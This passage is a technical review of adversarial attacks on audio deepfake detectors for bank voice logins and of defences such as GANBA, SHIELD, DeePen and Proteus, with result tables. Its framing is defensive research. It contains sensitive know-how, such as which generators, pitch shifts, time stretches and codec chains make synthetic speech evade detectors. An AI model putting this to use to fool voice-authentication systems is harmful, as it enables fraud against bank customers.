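Following one detail of the published method literally would undo the defence. Gomez-Alanis and colleagues write that the hardened detector came from the version of GANBA for attackers without access to the target, where the labels for step 2 are the target's own decisions to accept or reject. These labels suit an attacker, who wants a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target. But in a defence, a fake that fools the target would be labelled "genuine", and the detector would learn to accept it. Anyone repeating the defence would need to use the true labels instead.

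### GANBA's results before and after training

Gomez-Alanis and colleagues compared two ways of using the generator's attacks for defence. In the first, they trained the detector on a finished set of attacks. In the second, they used the detector they had trained alternately with the generator. They also tried adversarial training on PGD and FGSM attacks. The table below gives EERs in per cent. The joint EER covers the detector and verifier working together and counts both ordinary impostors and spoofing attacks.

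| Detector's training | Attack in the test | Detector, synthesis and conversion | Joint, synthesis and conversion | Detector, replay | Joint, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 5.85 | 19.87 | 4.62 | 13.12 |
| Ordinary | GANBA | not given | 50.12 | not given | 40.12 |
| On PGD attacks | PGD | 8.07 | 23.12 | 7.82 | 16.19 |
| On PGD attacks | GANBA | 17.65 | 38.39 | 15.03 | 34.32 |
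| On finished GANBA attacks | PGD | 5.33 | 19.22 | 4.22 | 12.34 |
| On finished GANBA attacks | GANBA | 5.45 | 19.66 | 4.37 | 12.48 |
| In turn with the generator | PGD | 4.46 | 18.15 | 3.53 | 11.24 |
| In turn with the generator | GANBA | 4.75 | 18.53 | 3.68 | 11.36 |

Alternating between training the detector and training the generator cut the joint EER under GANBA attacks from 50.12% to 18.53% for synthesis and conversion, and from 40.12% to 11.36% for replay. Most of this gain came from training on the generator's attacks rather than from alternating, since training on a finished set of attacks did almost as well. The remaining difference of about one percentage point is no larger than the variation between training runs that Jung and colleagues found for a similar detector.

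Detectors trained on GANBA's attacks also resisted PGD, but the detector trained on PGD attacks still had a joint EER of 38.39% under GANBA. This is a good reason to include generated attacks in a training mixture, though here too a budget limited PGD's perturbations but not the generator's.

Alternating training also seems to have produced a stronger attack. The earlier network, tested against a similar undefended system and with the same kind of copy, had reached joint EERs of 39.15% for synthesis and conversion and 36.63% for replay. Xiao and colleagues saw a larger effect on images. When they trained a copy of the target only once, the resulting generator fooled one digit classifier 30.7% of the time. The rate rose to 93.4% when they kept updating the copy on the generator's latest output.

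Gomez-Alanis and colleagues report no test of the hardened detector on unaltered fakes, so their results don't show whether hardening it helped against ordinary spoofing attacks. They claim that the hardened detector improved the joint EER on original attacks by 2.13 percentage points for synthesis and conversion and 1.96 for replay, and they repeat this in a later summary, *Voice Biometric Systems based on Deep Neural Networks*. These figures compare the undefended system on unaltered fakes with the hardened system on fakes altered by FGSM (17.74% and 11.16%).

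Results on altered fakes don't establish how well a detector handles ordinary ones, because altering a fake can make it easier to detect. In the earlier paper, FGSM with a budget of 2 lowered the EER from 5.91% to 2.01% for a detector that had never trained on attacks. The experiment doesn't show whether the hardened detector improved on ordinary fakes, though it may well have, since its training data was more varied.

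Gomez-Alanis and colleagues also do not report testing the hardened detector against a newly trained generator. Their test attacks came from a generator trained to fool a copy of the original, undefended system, and they used attacks from the same generator in the defences. An attacker facing the hardened detector would train a new generator against it, or against a copy of it. The 4.75% therefore measures how well the detector recognises a kind of attack that was used to build its defence. A new generator might do no better than the old one, or it might push the error rate back up towards 50%.

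### SHIELD: a generator inside the defence

Three years later, Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, used a generator to examine incoming recordings. They first built three attack generators from existing audio networks: a U-Net, SEGAN (designed to remove noise from speech) and OpGAN (designed to restore damaged recordings). They trained each one to fool several detectors at once while keeping the audio close to the original.

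The attacks worked on most detectors. Averaged over seven detectors and the three generators, accuracy fell from 95.49% to 59.77% on the 2019 data, from 99.44% to 38.45% on In-the-Wild, and from 98.41% to 51.18% on HalfTruth, a collection of recordings that mix genuine and synthetic speech. The size of the drop depended heavily on which generator attacked which detector. On the 2019 data, the U-Net cut RawNet3's accuracy from 99.92% to 0.32%, while SEGAN cut it only to 99.21%. A developer who trained or tested RawNet3 with SEGAN alone would have missed most of its vulnerability.

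SHIELD passes each incoming recording through its own generator and compares the input with the output. An attacked recording already contains traces of a generator, so its two versions should be more alike than those of a genuine recording, which has no such traces. A network based on RawNet3 takes each pair of versions and learns to place genuine pairs close to one another and far from attacked pairs. A small classifier then makes the decision.

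The table gives SHIELD's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the generators.

| Generators in attack and defence | 2019 data | In-the-Wild | HalfTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | 98.13 | 98.58 | 99.57 |
| Different types | 98.78 | 98.62 | 98.85 |

On the attacked 2019 data, the SENet defence from Wu and colleagues' 2020 study averaged 68.34%, and the LCNN defence from Kawa and colleagues' study averaged 85.12%. Those were defences against gradient attacks, and Uddin and colleagues don't report retraining them on generated attacks, so the comparison with SHIELD doesn't show that its design is better than ordinary adversarial training on the same attacks.

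"Different types" may also overstate how unfamiliar the test attacks were to the classifier. It means that the attack and the defence used different generators, but Uddin and colleagues don't make clear whether the classifier had trained on attacks from the generator used in the test.

A voice login would need more than SHIELD. Its two classes are genuine speech and fakes altered by an attack, and Uddin and colleagues give no accuracy for unaltered fakes. They also don't test an attacker who trains a generator against SHIELD itself. SHIELD might also mistake a genuine call for an attack if the customer's phone removes background noise with a neural network, because two of the three generators are adapted from tools for cleaning up audio.

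### A synthesiser that learns to avoid detection

GANBA and SHIELD's attackers alter existing fakes. An attacker can also change the synthesiser so that its speech gets past the detector without further processing. In 2020, Das and colleagues described earlier work that added a spoofing detector's output to a synthesiser's training loss, which deceived the detector and made the speech sound better.

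In November 2026, Cui, Salvi and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tried this with a modern synthesiser in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*. They adjusted only the vocoder, the last stage, which turns a spectrogram into a waveform. They tuned one version against RawNet2 and another against both RawNet2 and TSSD, a second waveform detector. Neither version was trained against AASIST. The table gives EERs in per cent.

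| Vocoder | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 3.40 | 0.85 |
| Tuned against RawNet2 | 39.05 | 38.33 | 21.09 |
| Tuned against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.87 | 43.31 | 23.26 |

The attack transferred well to other detectors. Tuning against RawNet2 harmed TSSD almost as much as RawNet2 itself and raised AASIST's EER about 25-fold. With its threshold fixed, RawNet2 did worse than its EER indicates, catching only 7.3% of the fakes from the second tuned vocoder while still accepting 94.6% of genuine recordings.

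Twenty expert listeners rated speech from both tuned vocoders as more realistic than speech from the original. An automatic measure of the distance between synthetic and genuine speech also fell, from 31.25 for the original to 22.95 and 17.81 for the tuned vocoders. Cui and colleagues suggest that detectors rely partly on flaws that people also find unpleasant, so removing those flaws makes the speech both harder to detect and better to listen to.

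That explanation is plausible, but Cui and colleagues report no control vocoder that had the same extra training without the detector's feedback, so the extra training may account for part of the better sound. The detectors were also easier to fool than a bank's should be, because all their synthetic training speech came from this one synthesiser with its original vocoder. Almost any change to the vocoder would have made the fakes unlike the ones the detectors were trained on. The study included no speaker verifier, so it is unknown whether the voices still matched their targets.

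Cui and colleagues name detectors that stay robust against such synthesisers as their ultimate goal. They didn't retrain any detector on the new speech.

### Reasons to train on generated attacks

The strongest reason to train against such a network is that other kinds of training data don't include its attacks. Speech from a tuned synthesiser contains no added perturbation, so there is no particular reason to expect a detector that has learned to withstand small changes to a waveform to catch it. GANBA's results are consistent with this, since training on PGD gave little protection against the generator.

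The attack in the Milan study transferred well between detectors, which also helps the defender. If tuning against RawNet2 removes cues that AASIST also uses, speech made with the help of one detector should be useful for training others. But perturbations computed on RawNet3 did so little harm to Kawa and colleagues' LCNN that training it on them would have helped very little.

Once the generator exists, producing speech also takes little effort. In *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created*, Wang and Yamagishi (2022) made ordinary training data by passing genuine recordings through neural vocoders, which avoids building a complete synthesiser for each speaker. Each output has the same speaker and words as its input, so the detector can compare the two directly. A developer could get matched pairs of genuine and adversarial recordings by tuning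 the vocoder against the current detector and retuning it as the detector improves. None of the studies above tried this.

### The two networks may go round in circles

Training a detector against a generator doesn't always make steady progress. A tiny example shows why. Suppose that fakes differ from genuine speech only in having a surplus w of energy in some frequency band, where genuine speech has w = 0. The detector gives θ points for each unit of surplus, and a higher score means that a recording seems more genuine. A fake then scores θ × w. The detector tries to lower this score and the generator tries to raise it, each by following its gradient with a step size of 0.5:

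θ ← θ − 0.5 · w, then w ← w + 0.5 · θ

The original fakes have w = 1, and the detector starts with θ = 0.

| Round | Detector's θ | Surplus w in the generator's fakes | Score of an original fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.03 | −0.20 | −1.03 |
| 6 | −0.11 | −1.02 | −0.11 |
| 9 | 1.02 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 1.03 | 0.22 |

By round 3 the detector has learned to penalise the surplus energy, and the generator has removed it and overshot. The detector then learns to penalise too little energy, the generator puts the energy back, and after 12 rounds both are close to where they began. More rounds don't help, because the pair keeps circling the balance point at θ = 0 and w = 0. How the detector scores fakes therefore depends heavily on when the developer stops training. Genuine speech always scores 0, while the original fakes score well below 0 at round 3 and well above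 0 at round 9.

Real networks have many more cues, and their training may stabilize where this example's doesn't. Gomez-Alanis and colleagues don't report the detector's performance round by round, so it is unclear whether GANBA went through such a phase. Developers can make forgetting less likely by including both the original fakes and attacks saved from earlier rounds in every batch. They can also test each saved version of the detector against all the earlier generators and keep the version with the best worst-case performance.

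Generators are also difficult to train. *Defense-GAN* (2018), which uses a generator to clean up images before classification, warns that a badly trained generator worsens results on both original and adversarial inputs.

A developer can avoid some of this trouble by giving the attacker a fixed list of alterations. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) does this with ROGUE, in which a language model decides which of several existing detectors to run on a recording. An opposing program learns to pick the alterations, such as compression or pitch shifting, that cause the most errors. It came to favour two codecs, pitch shifting, time stretching and quantisation. On those five, ROGUE's average accuracy was 74%, against about 68% for the same kind of system tuned without an opponent. The detectors themselves never changed,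 so this is evidence about choosing between detectors, not about hardening one. A fixed list also prevents the attacker from finding alterations the developer hadn't thought of, and finding those is much of the reason for training a generator.

### Learning the generator's traces

In GANBA, only fakes went through the generator, so the detector may have learned to recognise the generator's traces instead of synthetic speech. The hardened detector's results fit this explanation. Its EER on GANBA's altered fakes (4.75%) was lower than the undefended detector's on unaltered ones (5.85%), even though the generator was meant to make fakes harder to detect. But a real improvement in detecting synthetic speech would produce the same results.

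SHIELD deliberately relies on generator traces, which is reasonable as long as attackers' generators leave traces similar to those of its own generator. But an unfamiliar generator can give a detector much less evidence. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) presents an impersonation attack and tests the resulting speech on a detector trained on the 2019 data. The detector rated this speech much closer to genuine than it rated speech from YourTTS, a widely available synthesiser.

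Alavi's solution for filters was to apply them to both genuine and fake speech. Gomez-Alanis and colleagues' objection to doing this with a generator is somewhat persuasive, because a generator can change speech much more than a filter can. Including lightly altered genuine speech in training still seems worthwhile, because ordinary telephones process speech too. The developer should also test the detector on attacks from at least one generator that has a different architecture and was not used in training. If the detector fails only on those attacks, it has probably learned to recognize traces of the other generators.

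### Better fakes may leave fewer cues

At the balance point in the small example, θ = 0 and w = 0, the fakes match genuine speech and the detector ignores the cue. This suits someone building a synthesiser, who keeps the generator and discards the discriminator. It is a problem for a defender, who wants to keep the discriminator, because a perfect generator would leave it with nothing to detect.

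GANBA avoided this outcome partly because its generator was limited. It was a small network that could only alter existing fakes and had to preserve the speaker's embedding, so some signs of synthesis probably survived. The Milan vocoders had more freedom, and their speech moved closer to genuine speech in both human and automatic evaluations. Yet AASIST's EER rose only to 23%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so usable cues remained even for a detector that had not been trained on the new speech. Retraining AASIST on that speech would show how many. Cui and colleagues also changed only the vocoder, so the rhythm and intonation set by the synthesiser's earlier stage may still help detection.

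Training on a fake does harm if it has no cues left to distinguish it from genuine speech. The detector can reduce its loss on such fakes only by rating everything that sounds like them as more likely to be fake, including the speech of genuine customers. Developers should track how often the detector rejects genuine speech as the generator improves, and stop adding the generator's output when that rate rises without improving detection of held-out attacks.

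*Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) suggested using a spoofing detector's feedback to train a speech generator, and called for research on defences against the resulting speech. It also predicted that synthetic speech would eventually be indistinguishable from human speech, and that detectors would then need information from outside the recording. It reviewed devices that could provide this, including a microphone worn on the throat and a phone that senses the speaker's mouth movements with high-pitched sound. The pilot studies had only 38 and 21 speakers, and an ordinary telephone call carries neither device's signal.

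## Retraining on weaknesses found by automated testing

Training on gradients or against a generator usually requires access to a detector's internals, or to a copy of it. A developer can also look for weaknesses using only the detector's output. The method uses ordinary signal operations, such as compression, noise and reverberation, and works in a cycle:

1. Apply a range of changes to genuine recordings and fakes, and send the results to the detector.
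2. Discard any result in which the words or the voice are no longer recognisable. Among the rest, keep the changes that flip the detector's verdict.
3. Apply those changes to training recordings of both kinds, keep the true labels, and retrain.
4. Search again, both for old failures that survived the retraining and for new ones.

This search covers far fewer alterations than PGD, which can change each sample of a recording separately. A developer who varies compression, for example, chooses only a codec and a bitrate. The failures it finds are still worth fixing, because customers calling from echoing rooms over compressed lines can trigger them by accident. But a detector may still be vulnerable to an attacker who optimises the alterations after these failures are fixed, as Alavi's test of random filters showed.

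### DeePen: seventeen changes, one at a time

In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tested detectors against 17 kinds of change, each applied alone with random settings. The changes included background noise and music, echo, MP3 compression, filters, and shifts in pitch and speed. They applied each change to 200 genuine recordings and 200 fakes from the 2019 data, and to the same number from MLAAD, a multilingual collection of newer synthetic speech.

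All six published detectors and all three commercial systems in the results had serious weaknesses. The strongest published detector combined wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. It recognised every unaltered genuine recording from the 2019 data as genuine, but only 3% after time stretching, which changes the speed, and 10% after pitch shifting. The commercial systems recognised between 3% and 25% of the time-stretched genuine recordings. They also missed 31–43% of fakes after high-pass filtering, which removes low frequencies. A fourth commercial system tended to label all recordings as fake, whether or not they had been altered.

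Müller and colleagues then simulated a defender who knows the attacks. They trained their own wav2vec 2.0 detector with none, one, nine or all 17 of the alterations to speech, and averaged each result over five runs. Training on all 17 raised average accuracy on the 2019 data from 82.0% to 94.9%, while accuracy on unaltered speech fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 99.1%.

Training on some changes protected against others. Training on time stretching alone raised accuracy on pitch-shifted speech by 24.1 percentage points, slightly more than training on pitch shifting did (23.1). Müller and colleagues suggest that stretching a recording also alters its pitch. However, librosa, the software library they used, stretches speech without altering its pitch. It shifts pitch by stretching the recording and then resampling it, so a likelier explanation is that the two changes leave similar processing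 traces. Several kinds of noise also protected against one another. Training on echo, autotune or high-pass filtering raised accuracy on that same change by 27–36 points, but training on any other change raised it by at most 9.

### More genuine speech accepted, more fakes missed

Three of the 17 changes remained effective against the detector after it was trained on all of them. Its accuracy was 80.2% under pitch shifting, 84.5% under time stretching and 85.7% under high-pass filtering. On MLAAD, the detector also remained weak against these three, and its accuracy was even lower under Gaussian noise, at 78.9%. The table shows, for each class, the percentage of recordings in the 2019 data that the detector classified correctly before and after this training.

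| Change | Genuine, before | Genuine, after | Fake, before | Fake, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 100 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| Pitch shifting | 11.0 | 95.2 | 99.0 | 65.2 |
| Time stretching | 3.0 | 94.8 | 100 | 74.2 |
| High-pass filtering | 2.0 | 97.2 | 99.6 | 74.2 |
| Echo | 20.0 | 96.8 | 99.8 | 90.4 |
| MP3 compression | 80.2 | 99.6 | 100 | 97.0 |
| Average of all 17 and unaltered speech | 65.7 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 91.6 |

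Before retraining, the detector labeled almost all pitch-shifted speech as fake, which locks out customers but also stops attackers. After retraining, it missed 35% of pitch-shifted fakes, up from 1%. Across all conditions, the share of fakes it missed rose from 1.7% to 8.4%. Average accuracy still improved greatly, so a bank that looked only at that figure would overlook the increase in missed fakes.

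As with F-SAT, part of this may be a general shift in the scores, and Müller and colleagues don't report the EERs that would help check this. They also didn't use a speaker verifier, which might reject a voice shifted by up to five semitones.

The version trained on nine changes may suit a bank better. Müller and colleagues kept a change only if training on it protected best against at least one attack and raised accuracy against that attack by at least five points. This version's average accuracy was 94.6%, almost the same as with all 17 changes. Judging by the published averages, it missed about 5% of fakes overall and 19% of pitch-shifted ones.

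They also write that the nine changes generalise to unseen attacks, but there is little evidence for this. They chose the nine using results on all 17, so the other eight weren't really unseen. Accuracies on seven of those eight were also about 90% or more to begin with. The exception was pitch shifting, which is closely related to time stretching, one of the nine.

### Proteus: searching for combinations

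A real call may combine room echo, background noise and codec distortion. *Proteus* (June 2026) automatically searches for combinations that impair detection. Its three authors, including Müller, all work for Resemble AI, which sells the detector they tested.

The search draws on 35 types of change with about 110 variants, including the mobile telephone codecs GSM and AMR. Its quality check sends speech altered by a chain of these changes to the detector only if a speech recogniser transcribes it with a word error rate below 15% and a speaker model scores its similarity to the original voice above 0.80.

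Müller and colleagues describe two search methods. The breadth-first search tries every variant alone, keeps those that move the detector's score most, extends each with a second change, and repeats. The other method uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to learn which types of change work well after others. It could find longer chains of changes with fewer queries, but the paper has no results for it.

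The reported breadth-first run used four genuine recordings and four fakes. Of 17,405 candidate chains, 72% failed the quality check, which left 4,847. The 100 chains that moved the score most were all applied to genuine speech. In the most damaging two-step chain, artificial reverberation followed by a common codec moved a genuine recording's score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 (genuine) to 1 (fake). The size of the effect also depended on which changes were combined and in what order. In one three-step chain, the first two changes moved the score by 0.16 and 0.13, and MP3 compression then moved it by 0.51.

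That chain also points to a limitation of the search. After the first round, the search may drop a change that has little effect alone but would make a later change damaging. The search is not exhaustive, although Müller and colleagues call it that. Trying every pair of variants on eight recordings would take almost 97,000 tests, over five times as many as they ran. A model could therefore still have weaknesses even if the search found none.

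Resemble AI adds the damaging chains to the detector's training data, applying them to both genuine and fake speech, and then searches again. On its *Proteus* web page, the company says this second search confirms that the fix worked. Neither the page nor the paper gives figures for the retrained detector, so it is unknown how many weaknesses disappeared, how many new ones appeared, or what happened to accuracy on ordinary speech. The paper also gives no score shifts for the fakes, which a bank most needs to know.

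### Changes that make fakes look genuine

Four genuine recordings are too few to establish that detectors err mainly by rejecting altered genuine speech. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) found the opposite when they played recordings through loudspeakers and re-recorded them, using 109 speaker and microphone combinations. A wav2vec 2.0 detector still recognised 97.7% of the genuine recordings, but the share of fakes it caught fell by 29–42 percentage points, depending on the synthesiser. Its EER rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Adding noise to the originals had little effect, so the playback probably removed traces that the detector relied on.

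They then retrained the detector on speech processed with the measured acoustics of the same setups. A real defender wouldn't know the attacker's room and equipment, but even with this advantage the EER fell only to 11.1%. The processing reproduces the echoes and tone of each setup but not its noise or distortion, which may partly explain why the EER didn't fall further. A developer who trains on simulated changes should therefore also test on real ones.

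### Which failures to keep

A failure is worth keeping only if the altered speech would still be useful to an attacker or could come from a real customer. Proteus checks the words and the voice. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) instead required a score of at least 3 out of 5 on an automatic measure of sound quality. For a voice login, the best check is the bank's own speaker verifier, because it determines which fakes could pass.

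Keeping only the examples with the largest score shifts can fill the training data with near-copies of one failure. In the Proteus run, it would have selected no fakes. A developer can avoid both problems by ranking genuine speech and fakes separately and limiting how many examples come from each family of changes. *FoeGlass* (2026), which looks for weaknesses by varying the synthetic speech, sets a minimum diversity for the failures it collects and notes that diversity has to be balanced against their success rate.

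The developer can also measure how much each change helps by leaving out one at a time. Li and colleagues did this with ROGUE, the system described above that learns which detectors to run. Average accuracy fell from 74% to 68% without EnCodec, a codec built from neural networks, but stayed at 74% without quantisation.

Many new synthesisers use a neural codec to produce their final waveform, so some developers pass genuine speech through such a codec and label it fake for training. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) tested how detectors trained this way handle speech that has merely been compressed. One had an EER of 1.0% on the original recordings in the Fake-or-Real dataset and 51.2% after compression with seven neural codecs. It had probably learned to treat codec traces as signs of a fake.

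Abdullah and colleagues trained their own detector with the true labels and taught it to represent each recording and its compressed version similarly. Its EER was 9.8% on the compressed recordings. But its EER was 31.3% on another dataset's fakes, which came from synthesisers that use codecs, compared with 3.7% for the detector trained with "fake" labels. A bank whose customers use neural codecs has to keep the true labels and find another way to detect fakes from these synthesisers.

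### Holding back changes for testing

Testing the detector on new recordings with the same changes shows only whether it has learned those changes. To find out whether it can handle others, the developer must keep some changes out of both training and the choice of training data. The developer should hold out whole families of related changes, because training on time stretching also partly prepares a detector for pitch shifting.

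Abdullah and colleagues trained one version of their detector on a single codec, SNAC. On Fake-or-Real recordings compressed with the six other codecs, its average EER was 21.7%, compared with 38.7% for a version trained without compressed speech and 9.6% for one trained on all seven codecs. Training on one codec therefore helped with unfamiliar ones, but the EER was still more than twice as high as when the detector had trained on them, so testing only on familiar codecs would overstate its robustness. Li and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a detector on the four hardest of 18 changes improved its robustness to others.

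Some tests should come from outside the team. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a team that entered a contest to produce speech that evades detectors, and reports that the team's internal tests ranked its two entries in the wrong order. Reverberation lowered the AUC in those tests only from 0.880 to 0.868, but the entry with reverberation came first in the contest.

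### Noticing that old weaknesses have returned

Retraining only on the latest failures can bring back weaknesses that earlier retraining fixed. *Traceback Translators Against Forgetting in Continual Fake Speech Detection* (2026) describes this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in detectors fine-tuned only on new data. The usual remedy is replay, which here means mixing a sample of old training data into each update.

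Xiao and Vu (2026), in *What Affects the Performance of Fake Audio Detection?*, updated three detectors on 19 synthesisers in turn. Replay gave the most consistently low error rates in both orders tested. A method that penalised changes in the detector's output worked much worse for the smaller detectors in some orders. The choice of stored examples also matters. Febrinanto, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Rehearsal with Auxiliary-Informed Sampling for Audio Deepfake Detection*, stored a deliberately varied sample and reported an average EER of 1.95% over five rounds. These experiments added new synthesisers, not new signal changes, but the same precaution takes little effort for both.

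Replay reduces forgetting, but the developer still needs a permanent test set to detect it. The set should include every audio change that has exposed a weakness so far, applied to recordings that never enter training. After each update, the developer should compare the results for each change with those from before the update, separately for genuine speech and fakes. The set has to be large, because with 100 fakes per change, as in DeePen's test half, a rise in missed fakes from 2% to 5% is only three recordings and could easily be chance.

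### When to stop

Retraining covers only the changes someone has thought to include, so the cycle of testing and retraining has no natural end. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) makes this objection to training on altered recordings, and favours a detector designed so that a given change can't affect it. Its own detector achieves this only for changes in playback speed.

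One reasonable rule for ending a round of retraining is to set limits in advance on missed fakes and rejected customers, then stop when both stay within those limits in a fresh search that uses new recordings and audio changes held back from training. Testing a random sample from a defined set of changes can also give a probabilistic bound on the remaining failures, which a search for the worst cases can't.

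The developer should also reject an update that worsens performance too much elsewhere. When Abdullah and colleagues trained on all seven codecs, the EER on compressed In-the-Wild recordings barely changed (23.5% to 23.4%), while the EER on the unaltered ones rose from 8.3% to 18.0%. On Fake-or-Real, the same training lowered both EERs, so testing on that dataset alone would have missed the problem.

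A detector that passes still needs to be retested later. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) recommends regular audits and new thresholds as conditions change, and argues that attackers will eventually outpace any detector tuned to a fixed set of data. New codecs, new synthesisers and changes to the telephone service are good reasons to test again.

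## Judging the trained detector on ordinary speech and against an informed attacker

Almost everyone who calls a bank is a genuine customer with unaltered speech. Before a bank replaces its detector with an adversarially trained one, it needs to know how many more of these callers the new detector will reject. It also needs to know whether the new detector withstands an attacker who knows about the training, because attacks designed for the old detector are easier to withstand.

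### The price on ordinary speech

Published results disagree on whether adversarial training makes a detector worse on unattacked speech. The table gives figures in per cent. One of the studies included, *Training Strategies for a Lightweight Countermeasure Model for Automatic Speaker Verification* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), used adversarial examples only to improve accuracy on unattacked speech and reports no results under attack. For RawNet3, the "before" figures are for a detector already trained with random audio effects.

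| Detector | Training attacks | Test speech | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet (Wu and colleagues) | PGD on spectra | 2019 development set | Accuracy | 99.97 | 99.75 |
| VGG-like (Wu and colleagues) | PGD on spectra | 2019 development set | Accuracy | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| LCNN (Kawa and colleagues) | FGSM, PGD and FAB | Three pooled datasets | EER | 2.27 | 8.82 |
| RawNet3 (Zhang and colleagues) | PGD on the waveform | DeepFakeVox-HQ | Average accuracy | 96.2 | 88.6 |
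| RawNet3 (Zhang and colleagues) | F-SAT, 4–8 kHz | DeepFakeVox-HQ | Average accuracy | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 (Alavi) | Adjusted filters | 2019 evaluation set | EER | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 (Alavi) | Additive noise | 2019 evaluation set | EER | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| ResNet (Liao and colleagues) | Perturbed genuine speech | 2021 evaluation set | EER | 5.10 | 4.59 |

The LCNN's result is the worst for customers. At the EER threshold, adversarial training raises the share of genuine callers it rejects from 2.27% to 8.82%, and the share of ordinary fakes it accepts rises by the same amount. A bank could lower the threshold to reject only 2.27% of genuine callers again, but the detector would then accept even more fakes. Kawa and colleagues call the new EER "still satisfactory". That may be true for flagging suspicious clips online, but it is hard to accept at a bank, which would turn away 655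 more customers in every 10,000.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the test data. Wu and colleagues tested on fakes from the same six spoofing methods as in training, and their detectors made almost no errors to begin with. The SENet's accuracy fell by only 0.22 percentage points, but its errors rose roughly ninefold, from about 7 to about 62 out of 24,844 recordings if the test used the whole development set. If all 62 were genuine recordings, the detector would reject 2.4% of genuine speech. The LCNN's test had fakes from more than 100 generation methods, which left much more room for the error rate to rise.

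The size of the training perturbations also affects performance on ordinary speech, though it is hard to compare across studies that alter different representations. Alavi varied it within one study. The wav2vec 2.0 detector's EER on the 2019 evaluation set was 1.4–1.5% with the filters' energy limited to 0.25 or 1, and 2.6% with a limit of 4. Zhang and colleagues' results show a similar effect, with higher accuracy when training perturbed a narrower frequency band. F-SAT on the whole range from 0 to 8 kHz gave an average accuracy of 89.8% on unattacked speech, compared with 94.0% for 2–8 kHz and 97.0% for 4–8 kHz.

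The third source of disagreement is the baseline. The F-SAT paper's abstract reports a 7.7% improvement on clean samples over plain RawNet3. Its tables show a larger gain, from 86.0% to 97.0% average accuracy. But random effects alone raised average accuracy to 96.2%, so F-SAT added 0.8 points. On the 2019 data, the full method caught 98.2% of fakes, compared with 90.8% for plain RawNet3, but it rejected 5% of genuine recordings instead of 3%.

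A suitable baseline can also show that a loss of accuracy doesn't come from the adversarial part of the training. In Alavi's study, training on random filters raised the EER on the 2019 data to 1.6%, slightly more than training on adjusted filters did, so most of the increase came from training on filtered speech rather than from adjusting the filters. Adjusting them did seem to raise the EER further on speech compressed with unfamiliar codecs, where it was 1.1% for the standard detector, 1.5% with random filters and 2.0% with adjusted ones.

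Because of these drawbacks, adjusted filters did worse than random ones in Alavi's first preregistered comparison, which averaged the EERs under attack, on telephone speech, on compressed speech and on real-world recordings. The average was 6.8% with adjusted filters and 5.9% with random ones, so the hypothesis failed. The registered result in favour of adjusted filters came from a second study, which used smaller filter budgets and took the EER under attack on real-world recordings as its main measure. In that study too, adjusted filters did worse on other measures. Over five new training runs, their EER was 0.8 points higher than with random filters on compressed speech and 2.1 points higher on unattacked real-world recordings.

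The improvement that Liao and colleagues found is weak evidence that adversarial training does not reduce accuracy on ordinary speech. They perturbed genuine recordings using a network trained to recognise speakers, and labelled the results as a separate "adversarial" class instead of keeping their true label. When they computed new perturbations before each epoch, the EER fell from 5.10% to 4.59%. But when they trained smaller detectors to imitate the large ones, the EER was higher with the adversarial examples recomputed every epoch (4.76%) than without adversarial examples (4.44%). Jung and colleagues' retraining runs showed that random starting values alone can change the EER by this much.

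GANBA is missing from the table because Gomez-Alanis and colleagues gave no result for their hardened detector on unaltered fakes.

### Overfitting to the attack

Adversarial training can go wrong in two ways that ordinary training can't, and results on unattacked speech may reveal neither.

Catastrophic overfitting mostly affects training on single-step attacks. The detector learns to distort its loss surface so that one large step along the gradient no longer works as an attack. Its error on the training attacks falls, while its error under a many-step attack rises sharply, often within a single epoch. A developer who monitors only the training attack will see an improvement and miss the failure.

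This might have happened to the RawNet3 that Zhang and colleagues trained on perturbed waveforms, which caught only 12.4% of attacked fakes. To save time, they used one or two attack steps with a large budget, conditions in which such collapses tend to occur. They give no results by epoch that would confirm it.

Robust overfitting is slower and also affects PGD training. After some point, the detector keeps improving on attacked versions of its training recordings but gets worse on attacked versions of new ones. Its accuracy on ordinary new speech may still be rising, so a developer who uses that accuracy to choose the final checkpoint will tend to pick one from too late in training.

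The remedy for both is to attack a validation set after every epoch, with more steps than in training, and to keep the checkpoint that does best on a carefully chosen measure. Kawa and colleagues chose theirs with a rule meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting. The rule multiplies together the accuracies on ordinary, unaltered speech and on each attack, divides the product by the sum of those accuracies, and multiplies the result by the number of accuracies. Suppose one checkpoint is 98% accurate on ordinary speech and 85% accurate on each of three attacks, and another is 91% and 88% accurate. The rule scores them 0.68 and 0.70 and so selects the second, which makes more than four times as many errors on ordinary speech. The rule may have contributed to the LCNN's high EER, because the product includes three terms for attacks and only one for ordinary speech.

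A bank would do better to set a limit on how many genuine callers the detector may reject, discard every checkpoint that exceeds it, and choose the remaining checkpoint that misses the fewest adversarially altered fakes.

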